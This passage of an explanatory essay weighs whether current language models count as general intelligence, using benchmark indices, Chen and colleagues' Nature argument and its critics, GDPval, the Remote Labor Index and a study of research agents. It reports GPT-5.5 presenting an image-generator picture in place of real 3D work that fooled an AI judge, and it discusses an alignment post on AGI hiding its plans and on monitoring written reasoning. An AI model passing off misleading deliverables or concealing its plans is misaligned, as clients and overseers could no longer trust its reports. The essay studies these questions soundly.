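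Even the order of the top models is uncertain. The four highest in that edition are within 1.5 points of each other, and each has a margin of error of about 3 points. Two of them, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are half a point apart, yet Opus 5 got almost four times Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard conditions. A user who needs a system to explore something new would learn little from the two models' positions on the index.

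In Epoch AI's own analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component of the index's data gives every benchmark a positive weight but captures only about half the variation. The second dimension, "Claudiness", is named after Anthropic's Claude models.

Adding people would cause a bigger problem. The index assumes that the tests have the same order of difficulty for every test-taker. In March 2026, however, the best LLMs scored almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that members of the public could finish. If the index placed people according to those games, it would rank them far above every model of the time and wrongly predict that they could all answer graduate-level science questions. If it placed them according to the science questions, it would wrongly predict that they couldn't play the games.

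### How the weights decide the order

Suppose a test covers ten domains and marks each out of 10. A chess engine scores 10 in chess and 0 in the other nine. An LLM scores 8 in seven domains and 2 in the other three, including chess. A person scores 6 in all ten. With equal weights, the LLM averages 6.2, the person 6 and the engine 1.

A small change in the weights can erase the LLM's lead over the person. The LLM's three weak domains carry 30% of the weight, and the person overtakes it once those domains carry more than a third. Splitting a domain can shift the weights this far, even if no one intends it. If the examiners split one of the weak domains in two, as some lists do with memory, and the LLM scores 2 in both halves, its average over eleven equally weighted domains falls to 5.8, while the person still averages 6.

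The next table shows what happens when the engine's domain gets more weight and the other nine share the rest equally.

| Weight on the engine's domain | Engine | LLM | Person | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 6.2 | 6.0 | LLM, person, engine |
| 20% | 2.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 | Person, LLM, engine |
| 50% | 5.0 | 4.3 | 6.0 | Person, engine, LLM |
| 70% | 7.0 | 3.4 | 6.0 | Engine, person, LLM |

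The engine ranks above the LLM only when chess carries more than 45% of the weight, and above the person only when chess carries more than 60%. Someone who wants a chess opponent could reasonably use such weights, but they would make no sense in a test of general ability. The LLM therefore ranks above the engine under nearly any weights suited to such a test, while a small, reasonable change in the weights is enough to reverse the order of the LLM and the person.

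If one system is at least as good as another in every domain, the choice of weights doesn't change their order. An older LLM that scores 6 in the seven strong domains and 1 in the weak ones ranks below the newer LLM whatever the weights. Successive generations of LLMs often come close to this pattern, which helps explain why one index can rank them reasonably well.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that ranking intelligent beings on a single line requires arbitrary choices. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and say that it becomes more general as the range of goals and environments grows. But there are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to divide or weight them. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, perhaps with a penalty for failing at important tasks, while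 an equally plausible formula gives a very different result.

They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". These words describe how similar a mind is to ours, not how good it is, and similarity comes in degrees. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's. An AI system can also behave in familiar ways but work in an unfamiliar way, so they expect it to combine superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make.

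An image classifier may recognise objects reliably under a huge range of conditions and still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Critics treat such errors as proof that the classifier understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, which might look just as ridiculous to a being immune to them, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence.

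The same reasoning applies to impressive results such as a high IQ score, because abilities that go together in people may not go together in a machine.

If intelligence can't be measured on a single line, AI doesn't have to pass through a human level on its way to superintelligence, though people often assume it must. In the ten-domain example, developers could raise the LLM's seven strong scores from 8 to 10 and leave the other three at 2. The LLM would then be far above the person in most domains without ever having had a profile like hers.

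The argument against a single line is strongest for comparisons between very different kinds of minds. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that reducing intelligence to a line loses a huge amount of information to the extent that abilities correlate weakly. Abilities correlate fairly strongly among LLMs, so an index that compares only LLMs loses less information.

Even with arbitrary weights, some rankings hold under every weighting that anyone would seriously propose. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider chess programs and self-driving cars narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. They say that LLMs are arguably still considerably narrower than people too, but that this depends on how we divide up tasks and environments.

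### Are people general?

The person in the ten-domain example scores 6 everywhere, which assumes that people are general. The AI researcher Yann LeCun disputes this. As The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports, he said on a podcast in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they can't remember enough possible continuations. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes an earlier talk in which he said he avoids the term AGI because human intelligence is specialised.

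Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he called brains "extremely general" because, given enough time, memory and data, their architecture could in theory learn anything a computer can compute. He described brains and AI foundation models, which include LLMs, as approximate Turing machines, after Alan Turing's theoretical computer that can carry out any computation. He also found it remarkable that people had invented chess and airliners with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

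In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth co-author argue that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, finite memory, time and attention limit people to a tiny fraction of possible problems. In their view, people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. They also argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, is good only by human standards, because a program that beats him isn't particularly difficult to write.

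Both sides rely on arguments that would also support false conclusions. With unlimited time and memory, the computer that ran MYCIN could also carry out any computation, but MYCIN was still narrow. So what a system could learn in theory is poor evidence of what it will learn in a lifetime.

If every possible problem counts equally, people, LLMs and Deep Blue can all handle almost none of them, so that standard can't distinguish the broadest from the narrowest. The Carlsen example is about ability rather than breadth, because losing to a chess engine doesn't reduce the number of other things he can do.

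Goldfeder and colleagues make a better argument from Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is harder than chess for computers but easier for people. Evolution made people good at what their ancestors needed to survive, so the tasks we find easy aren't necessarily simple. This is a good reason to doubt any scale of difficulty based on human performance.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than their language suggests. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people can accomplish or quickly learn a wide range of tasks, and Hassabis accepts some specialisation. The dispute also doesn't divide the two men on LLMs. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that both doubted current LLMs would lead to human-level intelligence.

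Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with a goal they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. Such a system could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and could learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. However, they don't say how to decide which tasks are useful, so someone would still have to choose and weight them.

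### When LLMs set the standard

The marking scale can also make the person look uneven, as basing difficulty on the jagged system did earlier. If the examiners divide every score in the ten-domain example by the LLM's score in the same domain, the LLM gets 1 everywhere, while the person gets 0.75 in seven domains and 3 in the other three.

The online essay *Humans Are Spiky (In an LLM World)* applies this idea to work. For most of history, people were the only workers available, so employers divided tasks into jobs that suited them. An LLM placed in one of those jobs looks uneven because the job requires a human mixture of abilities. If LLM agents come to outnumber people, employers may design jobs around the agents instead, and human abilities may then look uneven. For example, learning quickly from little experience is valuable in an employee who has to learn on the job, but it matters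 much less if a company can train a system once and copy it wherever the same task comes up.

A critic in the discussion below the essay argues that one difference between people and LLMs doesn't depend on how we organise work. People can build a one-gigawatt power plant on their own, but LLMs would need human help even if they had suitable robot bodies. The reply is that people have spent millennia developing tools and institutions around human abilities, and only about two years doing so for LLM agents. On this view, better software around the models would make their poor vision and tendency to repeat failed actions matter much less.

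GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's harness, which gives the reply some support. But playing small games is very different from building a power plant, and the reply accepts some difference in generality. People also had to invent their own tools and institutions, starting with almost none. LLM agents that developed their own would be much better evidence of generality than agents that work well with software people built for them.

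## Do current language models already count as general intelligence?

LLMs arguably count as general intelligence if the term means handling a wide range of mental tasks about as well as an individual person. They don't if the term also means learning any skill a person can learn, or doing most skilled work unaided. Much of the public argument is about which standard to use, although people also disagree about what the models can do.

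The best-known argument that LLMs qualify is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, which Chen, Belkin and colleagues published in *Nature* in February 2026. They draw on philosophy, linguistics and computer science and conclude that the answer is yes. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made a similar case in 2023, arguing that the chatbots of the time had already achieved the most important parts of AGI.

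### What general intelligence doesn't require

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes: a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They treat people as clear cases of general intelligence and pocket calculators as clear failures, and they accept that any exact line between the two would be arbitrary. Erika Johnson, who wrote about the article for the University of California, lists four things that they don't require:

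- *Perfection.* Even experts have gaps in their own subjects.
- *Mastery of everything.* No individual can do every cognitive task.
- *A human design.* The brain is only one kind of cognitive architecture.
- *Superintelligence.* A system doesn't have to outdo people.

These exclusions are fair when comparing LLMs with individuals. A solicitor who can't program or read music still has general intelligence, so it would be odd to fail an LLM for similar gaps. But the solicitor doesn't meet the opening definition either, because it requires the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people do. She can do some of them and could learn many others. The comparison with individuals therefore either sets a lower standard than the definition or counts tasks that a system could learn to do.

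The conclusion Johnson quotes uses the individual standard: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, objects to a related shift from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The second term often adds requirements, such as autonomy or the ability to do most human jobs, that many intelligent people would not meet.

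Chen and colleagues then sort the evidence into three levels, each more demanding than the last.

| Level | What a system must do | Have LLMs reached it, according to Chen and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Read, write and hold an adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Win gold medals at olympiads, solve PhD-level problems in several fields, and reason competently about creative and practical matters | Yes |
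| Superhuman | Make revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | No, but very few people have either |

In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses by text and decides whether the other party is human. Johnson reports that in a 2025 version, judges identified OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, much more often than they identified the actual humans as human. Since a machine can't be more human than a person, the test evidently measures how well a conversation matches what judges expect from a human. Passing it is good evidence that a model can converse fluently, but only weak evidence of most other abilities. Chen and colleagues don't base their argument on the test, because they hold that no single test is decisive.

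### Can behaviour show intelligence?

We can't look inside other people's heads, so we judge their intelligence by how they talk, act and solve problems. Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way, using what philosophers call inference to the best explanation. If a new coworker explains a contract, finds an error in a budget and suggests a sensible way to settle a quarrel, the best explanation is that she is intelligent, because nobody could have coached her for all three.

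The philosopher Tim Maudlin replies in the discussion on Daily Nous that the best explanation of a behaviour depends on everything we know, including how the behaviour came about. A quick look is usually enough to tell whether the fruit in a shop is real, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had spent a long time making convincing imitations. His extreme case is a look-up table, an enormous list that pairs every possible typed conversation with a good reply. It would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent.

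The look-up table proves that good answers don't guarantee intelligence, but intelligence could still be a good explanation of an LLM's answers. We know why the table works, because someone wrote every reply in advance. Nobody did that for an LLM, and Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says researchers don't understand why they succeeded in building such capable systems. The serious rival explanation is that the LLM was trained on similar problems, so performance on new tasks matters more to this argument than exam results.

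Chen and colleagues also answer several objections about what LLMs lack. One objection is that LLMs have no bodies. They reply that we would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't diminish his intelligence. Daniel Story, another participant in the discussion, finds this hard to reconcile with their definition, because controlling a body is arguably one of the cognitive tasks people do. The alien could therefore be intelligent without meeting the definition.

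LLMs also don't set their own goals. Chen and colleagues compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when someone asked. In the same discussion, Will Conner objects that general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively. Whether a system must choose its own goals depends on what "general intelligence" means, but experiments can show whether a system changes course when a plan fails.

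Their replies about errors and learning are less convincing. They say that models invent facts but that people also misremember things and insist that they are right. However, a professor can usually say which of her answers are shaky, while most of the models in Hou and colleagues' betting test, none of them a top commercial one, couldn't. Their reply about the huge amount of data that LLMs need is that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery is as good as one who took a single year. The two are equally good at chess, but the faster learner would have a clear advantage if both had to take up an unfamiliar game.

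### Benchmarks and flexibility

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reject Chen and colleagues' conclusion that current language models already count as general intelligence. They argue that Chen and colleagues confuse success on tests with general intelligence, which requires flexibility in unfamiliar and uncertain situations. The essay expands a short reply they published in *Nature*.

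A benchmark tests one skill under controlled conditions, and developers can train a model on the test itself or on very similar material. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical research in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unstable after minor changes. If a model can name the right diagnosis without seeing the scan, its score is weak evidence that it can read scans.

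They also argue that similar outputs can come from very different processes. Pigeons can learn to recognize people in photographs, even in photographs they have never seen, but this doesn't mean that they reason abstractly. In a study of news sources, LLMs and people often gave the same reliability ratings. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, whereas the models tended to give confident verdicts.

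The news study is useful because the difference in process had a practical effect. Someone who relied on the models would get the worst advice in the cases that most needed caution. A difference that never affected results would be a much weaker reason to deny that a system is intelligent, unless intelligence means working the way people do.

Their historical argument is only partly right. They say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, and that later writers weakened the term by equating it with benchmark scores or economically useful work. This fits Wang and Goertzel's definition, which emphasizes new areas. But Gubrud's 1997 definition already referred to human jobs, so an economic standard is as old as the term.

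Quattrociocchi and colleagues also rely on economic evidence, citing an estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% in ten years. But that is a forecast, and productivity depends on how quickly firms adopt a technology as well as on what it can do, so a slow rise would be weak evidence about the models' abilities.

Some of their claims about what models can do have held up better than others. They describe models as brittle outside curated tests and unable to generalise reliably to anything new. GPT-6 Astra's later success on the ARC-AGI-3 games is hard to reconcile with a general inability to cope with novelty. Tests based on real work give more support to their claim that models struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up, evaluate and correct the work.

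### Professional tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, tested models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. The occupations include social worker, film editor and estate agent, and the tasks came from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Experts compared a model's work with a professional's and chose the one they preferred.

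In 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues found that the best models were approaching the quality of the experts' work. In later results, the top model won or tied about 74% of its comparisons with the experts' work. Because that figure includes ties, it isn't the share of comparisons in which experts preferred the model's work.

Newer models also take fewer steps. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per GDPval task at its highest effort setting, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Opus 5. The number of turns measures efficiency but doesn't show whether the work was better.

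GDPval is strong evidence for the range that Chen and colleagues claim, since no one person could do competent work in all 44 occupations. But Brand and Burnham point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Even very high scores wouldn't show that a model could do a whole job, because most jobs also involve working out what needs doing.

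### Whole freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on complete pieces of paid work. They collected 240 projects, mostly by buying past work from freelancers in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects total more than 6,000 hours of work in 23 fields.

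An agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver everything the client ordered. Three people compare the result with the professional's version and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. The 2026 scores in the table come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

| Results published | Model or agent | Projects completed to a professional standard |
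|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.7% |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5 a slightly higher score of 16.1%. At either score, Fable 5 completed fewer than 40 of the 240 projects. Part of the rise since 2025 probably comes from a better harness. The 2026 agents had more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticised their work until it approved the result or the budget ran out.

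In the 2025 tests, human evaluators judged 46% of the agents' deliverables poor in quality and 36% incomplete. The failures included an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. The 2026 failures can be harder to spot. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was crude and had no textures.

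The fake picture also shows why automated marking is unreliable here. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models' work. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human judges did. To catch the fake, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, which current agents do poorly.

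A score of 15.8% doesn't refute the claim that LLMs are as general as an individual. Different specialists set the human standard for each kind of project, and no one person could do them all. An intelligent adult who had never used animation or architectural software might complete fewer projects than Fable 5. The score is much better evidence against the claim that LLMs can do most remote work, especially because the index leaves out teamwork and jobs that involve talking to the client.

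### Two research projects

Unlike freelancers working from a brief, researchers have to decide for themselves what to try and when to give up. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that LLMs adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect a change in the kind of data going into a model for tables.

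For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and separate computing credits for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed its two papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

The agents did almost all of the engineering without help. They searched the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code that reproduced their results. Kirgis and colleagues had to fix one software bug themselves. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

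The agents' judgement was much worse. The one working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small, inadequate tests, then built their papers around weak negative results. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the experts later found, but the agents usually responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and both papers broke the conference's page limit.

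Running in OpenAI's own harness, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted one of the questions and failed in nearly all the same ways. But two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also answered the questions earlier by their own methods, which could have made them judge the papers more harshly.

The standard was extremely high, and few adults could write an acceptable NeurIPS paper in six days or even six months. But dropping a good idea after one poor test, ignoring a page limit and leaving most of the money unspent aren't failures of specialist knowledge, and they would also spoil an ordinary project such as a kitchen renovation.

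The results also weaken the claim that LLMs have fully reached Chen and colleagues' expert level, which includes PhD-level problem solving. Exams test this with problems already formulated. A PhD student also has to work out which problem is worth solving and judge whether her evidence is good enough, and the agents did both badly.

### Why tasks and projects give different results

Compounding errors account for some of the gap. Suppose a project has ten steps, and one failed step ruins it. An agent that succeeds at each step 83% of the time, independently of the others, will complete 0.83¹⁰ of its projects, or about 16%. With a 69% success rate per step, it will complete only 2.4%. These figures are close to the best Remote Labor Index scores of 2026 and 2025, respectively, so a moderate improvement at each step could multiply the number of finished projects by six.

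But accumulated errors can't be the whole explanation, because they would make longer projects fail more often. The Center for AI Safety found instead that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took professionals longer. Models still can't do some jobs that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, but in minutes they finish some coding projects that would take a person hours. A single missing ability can ruin a project of any length, just as a zero in one domain reduced GPT-5's geometric mean to zero.

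A flat curve like this would have a normalised generality of about zero. The examples suggest that the models' successes are oddly scattered and that working hours are a poor measure of how difficult a task is for a machine.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* shows a similar gap within long professional tasks for newer models. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest pass rate, 45.9% of 122 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6%. Gemini's average score is much higher, at 77.4%, which suggests that it often does most of a task correctly without meeting the full requirements, and a client may have no use for incomplete work.

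Tests of bounded tasks are better for measuring how many kinds of thing a system can do when someone sets up the work, while tests of projects show whether it can combine those abilities and notice its own mistakes. An LLM can do far more kinds of bounded task than any one employee and still need an employee to direct it.

### How the verdict depends on the definition

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies rival definitions to the common claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Its verdicts are based on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the last column of the table adds what has changed since.

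| What the definition counts | Verdict on the earlier systems | Newer evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on a range of tasks | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough and the models really do better | Later GDPval results strengthen the case |
| Ability to do most economically valuable work | Undecided without evidence of broad replacement of workers | The Remote Labor Index points to no |
| Level and breadth of performance, as in "Levels of AGI" | No, only "Emerging" | Models have improved, but the scale still has no agreed test |
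| A full profile of human mental abilities | No, because of gaps such as long-term memory | GPT-5's 57% was still the latest score in August 2026 |
| Efficient learning of new tasks | No, because models did badly on new puzzles | Astra beat the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Nothing, because the choice of abilities depends on people's values | No verdict | No test result could change this |

The common claim that language models outperform a well-educated adult at many tasks sounds stronger than it is. A system can do so and still be bad at other things the adult does well. Matching her full range of abilities is a harder test, and people who hear the claim may wrongly think that a system has passed it.

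The paper gives definitions based on task performance a low rating for stability, because someone can pick the tasks after seeing what the systems do well. This is a fair criticism of Chen and colleagues' levels, which include olympiad medals but not remembering a conversation from last week. They could reply that we judge other people just as informally. The ratings are less authoritative than they look in a table, because a single author selected, grouped and scored the definitions, and no independent evaluator has repeated the exercise.

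### Disagreements about facts and about words

Some of the dispute is about definitions and would continue even if everyone agreed about every test result. Experiments cannot establish whether "intelligence" should cover a system that has no goals of its own, reaches its answers differently from humans, or needs a thousand times as much practice as a child. They also cannot establish whether to compare a model with one adult or with the whole workforce. Writers can settle these questions for their own purposes by stating which definition they use.

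Other parts of the dispute are factual. Chen and colleagues' case would be much weaker if expert-level results regularly collapsed after small changes to the questions. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would have to give up several claims if agents began to complete most freelance projects and produce publishable research without direction. The evidence so far is mixed. Models have become good at unfamiliar problems with clear rules and goals, but Kirgis and colleagues' agents did badly when they had to decide what counted as progress.

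ARC Prize's refusal to call GPT-6 Astra AGI involves questions of both definition and fact. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It calls Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 meaningful progress toward generalisation. But no set of small games could show that a system can learn *any* human skill, so the score can't show that Astra meets the definition. ARC Prize also cautions that the games are much simpler than the real world, which is a factual point.

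ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a top score wouldn't prove AGI, so this isn't moving the goalposts. Astra's results did contradict ARC Prize's prediction that AI might need far more exploration than people, even in games it solved. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, which is much closer to the research that Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at.

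## What does the gap between language models and earlier AI imply?

The gap doesn't imply that LLMs are close to people, because a system can be far more general than a chess engine and still lack much of what an adult can do.

### From "far" to "near"

Even if LLMs are far from earlier AI, we can't conclude that they are close to human generality without knowing how far apart earlier AI and human generality are. People who draw this conclusion usually picture a line with earlier AI at one end and people at the other, on which moving far from one end seems to mean getting close to the other.

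Suppose someone counts the kinds of task that each of four systems can do. The counts below are invented. Weighting the tasks differently could reverse the order of the LLM and the adult, but assume the order is right. Scale A is the count itself. Scale B is the number of zeros in the count (its base-ten logarithm), so each step up means ten times as many kinds of task.

| System | Scale A: kinds of task | Scale B: zeros in the count |
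|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 1 | 0 |
| A system like Gato | 10 | 1 |
| LLM | 1,000 | 3 |
| Adult | 100,000 | 5 |

The two scales describe the same abilities and put the systems in the same order. The LLM has covered 1% of the distance from the engine to the adult on scale A, but 60% on scale B.

Anyone who concludes that LLMs are close to people therefore has to justify a unit of measurement as well as a ranking. Scale A makes sense if every kind of task matters equally, and scale B if each tenfold increase matters equally. Even the count on scale A depends on how tasks are divided, since "write a letter" could be one kind of task or fifty.

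A more useful unit might be the share of an adult's working hours that a system could take over. Ten percentage points would then mean the same amount of work anywhere on the scale. But to score an LLM, a tester would have to try it on the adult's work, and the LLM's distance from a chess engine wouldn't affect the score.

Placing AI systems on a line also implies that moving away from chess engines means moving toward people. Teaching an LLM fifty more languages would widen its lead over a chess engine in breadth, but would bring it no closer to an adult's ability to remember a conversation from last week.

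### What the gap shows about the pace of progress

The gap does show that AI became much broader in a few years, since GPT-3 came only three years after AlphaZero.

Predicting when AI will match people also requires the missing unit. Suppose the chess engine in the example dates from 2017 and the LLM from 2023. On scale A, AI gained 999 points in six years and has 99,000 to go, which would take almost 600 years at the same rate. On scale B, it gained three points and has two to go, which would take four years.

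Much of the jump also came from building systems that accept any request someone can put into words, a change that developers can't repeat. The LLM assistant of 2026 could already attempt everything on the earlier list of 13 tasks. Further progress has to come from doing tasks better and from abilities that training on text didn't provide, such as lasting memory. The speed of the first jump is weak evidence of how quickly these improvements will follow.

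Bender (2026), a linguist at the University of Washington, objects to crediting a single thing called AI with folding proteins, playing chess, translating and chatting, which makes it seem able to learn flexibly. She says that these are separate, purpose-built systems. That distinction is a good reason not to treat Deep Blue, AlphaFold and ChatGPT as stages in the growth of one system. Her argument is less convincing for translation and chat, since one LLM now does both with the same weights.

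Forecasters can accept all of this and still disagree on timelines, because they disagree about what is left to do. Those who think human generality came from larger brains and accumulated culture may expect larger models and more training to be enough, while those who think it required a special mechanism may expect progress to stall until researchers discover something similar. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses the limits of current mainstream approaches and what further advances would require.

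The same results can support both forecasts. The first forecaster may see the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores as a sign of a general ability to learn, and the second as the result of practice on puzzle games. The forecasters may also be predicting different things, since a system that does most well-defined office tasks could arrive long before one that can manage a building for a year without help.

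### Are current models evidence about future general systems?

Studying chess engines taught researchers little about how LLMs would behave. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a 2023 online post, applies similar reasoning to AGI alignment, the problem of getting AGI to pursue the goals people intend. The post argues that nobody would study the hand-written computer opponents in shooting games from around 2000 and expect the findings to apply to LLMs. Both are called "AI", but they work differently. Findings about LLMs may likewise fail to apply to AGI.

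The author's main argument starts with the fear that AGI would be able to model the world, plan toward its own goals and hide its plans. Humans can do all of this, and they have often fought viciously over small differences in values. Other researchers had argued that LLMs show no sign of such hidden planning, and that this is reassuring about AGI. The author agrees about LLMs but concludes instead that if they can't plan this way, they aren't the kind of system people were worried about.

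On this view, the same limitation makes LLMs safe and keeps them from being general. A model that can't pursue goals as people do also won't invent whole new fields of science. AI companies want to remove that limitation, and if they succeed, they will remove the safety too. Developers might make a small change to a model's design, continue to think of it as just an LLM, and not notice that their old reasons for trusting it no longer apply.

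In a reply, one commenter accepts that a shared label proves nothing but rejects the claim of "nearly no data". LLMs come from fairly simple, generic methods, yet they perform well on a wide variety of tasks. The commenter thinks this makes it very likely that they have captured at least some of the human brain's key capabilities. A future general system would probably need those capabilities too, so studying them now should be useful.

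The breadth of LLMs makes this reply plausible. The same argument would not have worked for Deep Blue, because people wrote its chess knowledge for chess alone. But two systems can both be able to reason and still have different goals. The commenter also warns against concluding that AGI will be easy to align because existing models were.

Other commenters question whether dangerous planning would have to be hidden. If a single run of an LLM's network, which produces one word or part of a word, is too simple for serious planning, the model can do such planning only by writing out its reasoning, which people can read. One commenter saw about a 15% chance of AI that could automate research and development despite this limitation, and another thought the chance was much higher. If such systems arrive, what researchers learn now about monitoring written reasoning will be directly relevant.

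The post's author later conceded that the title might not have been the most accurate. The restated claim, which is much easier to defend than the title, is that a single run of a current model doesn't necessarily include everything important in an AGI's thinking, so it would be bold to assume that AGI will have the same limitations.

The argument also relies on humans as the model for AGI. A commenter points out that the human example supports other conclusions too, since humans tend to care about each other and haven't destroyed the world. To know which human traits an AGI would share, we need to know whether the mechanism that produces them in humans would also produce them in an AGI.

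That test also works for evidence from current models. We learn nothing about an LLM from MYCIN's rules about bacteria, because the two systems share almost no mechanism. AlphaZero is a better precedent. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes self-play as a method that AlphaZero demonstrated and that is now emerging in language models. Researchers could still use what they had learned about self-play after they moved on from shogi.

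AI systems have also changed since the post appeared. Its author described LLMs as reacting almost by reflex, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 pursued research goals for days. These agents fit neither of the post's two categories well. The change doesn't refute the author, who called LLMs safe only under the training methods of the time and expected people to overlook the importance of later changes.

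The 2026 agents also provide a kind of evidence that the post's title dismisses. Some people hope that future systems will check their own plans, but these agents usually responded to AI reviewers' criticisms by just adding caveats. That weakness is worth studying now if developers build general systems out of agents like these, though the finding may not apply to a completely different design.

### What breadth changes in practice

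MYCIN's builders could list its uses, but nobody can do this for an LLM. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes how ChatGPT could write rap lyrics, do students' homework and generate convincing peer reviews of scientific papers. The European Commission needed a legal test for general-purpose AI models and considered using a precise list of tasks and capabilities, but concluded in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that this wasn't feasible.

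Testing before release can therefore cover only a sample of the uses. Suppose a letting agency builds a chatbot that answers tenants' questions about their leases. The company that trained the underlying model has never seen those leases and may not know the agency exists. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, EU law requires the model's developer to tell companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations. The agency still has to check that the model can handle its own leases.

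Breadth also means that one flaw can affect many products. A mistake in how Deep Blue judged king safety could only make it lose chess games. A flaw in an LLM could affect the letting agency's chatbot, a programming tool and a homework helper, because all three may use the same model.

In Kirgis and colleagues' study, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 gave up its most ambitious ideas too early on both of its research questions, which were unrelated. Two projects can't show how often this happens in commercial products, but they show the same fault appearing in different subjects.

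Shared flaws also make it harder to get a second opinion. Suppose an office checks each contract with three tools, and each tool has a 5% chance of missing a certain kind of error. If the tools fail independently, all three will miss about one such error in 8,000. If they all use the same model and always fail together, they will miss about one in 20. But a developer who fixes the model can fix all three tools at once.

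Because LLMs have uneven abilities, success in one field can also be a poor guide to performance in another, especially when the fields are dissimilar. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, compared 15 LLMs in four areas: attention and search, language, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They averaged each model's scores using methods that penalise weak areas to different degrees. The choice of method usually changed the result by less than 0.1 on a scale where most models scored between 1.6 and 4.5, so each model's abilities were fairly even across the four areas.

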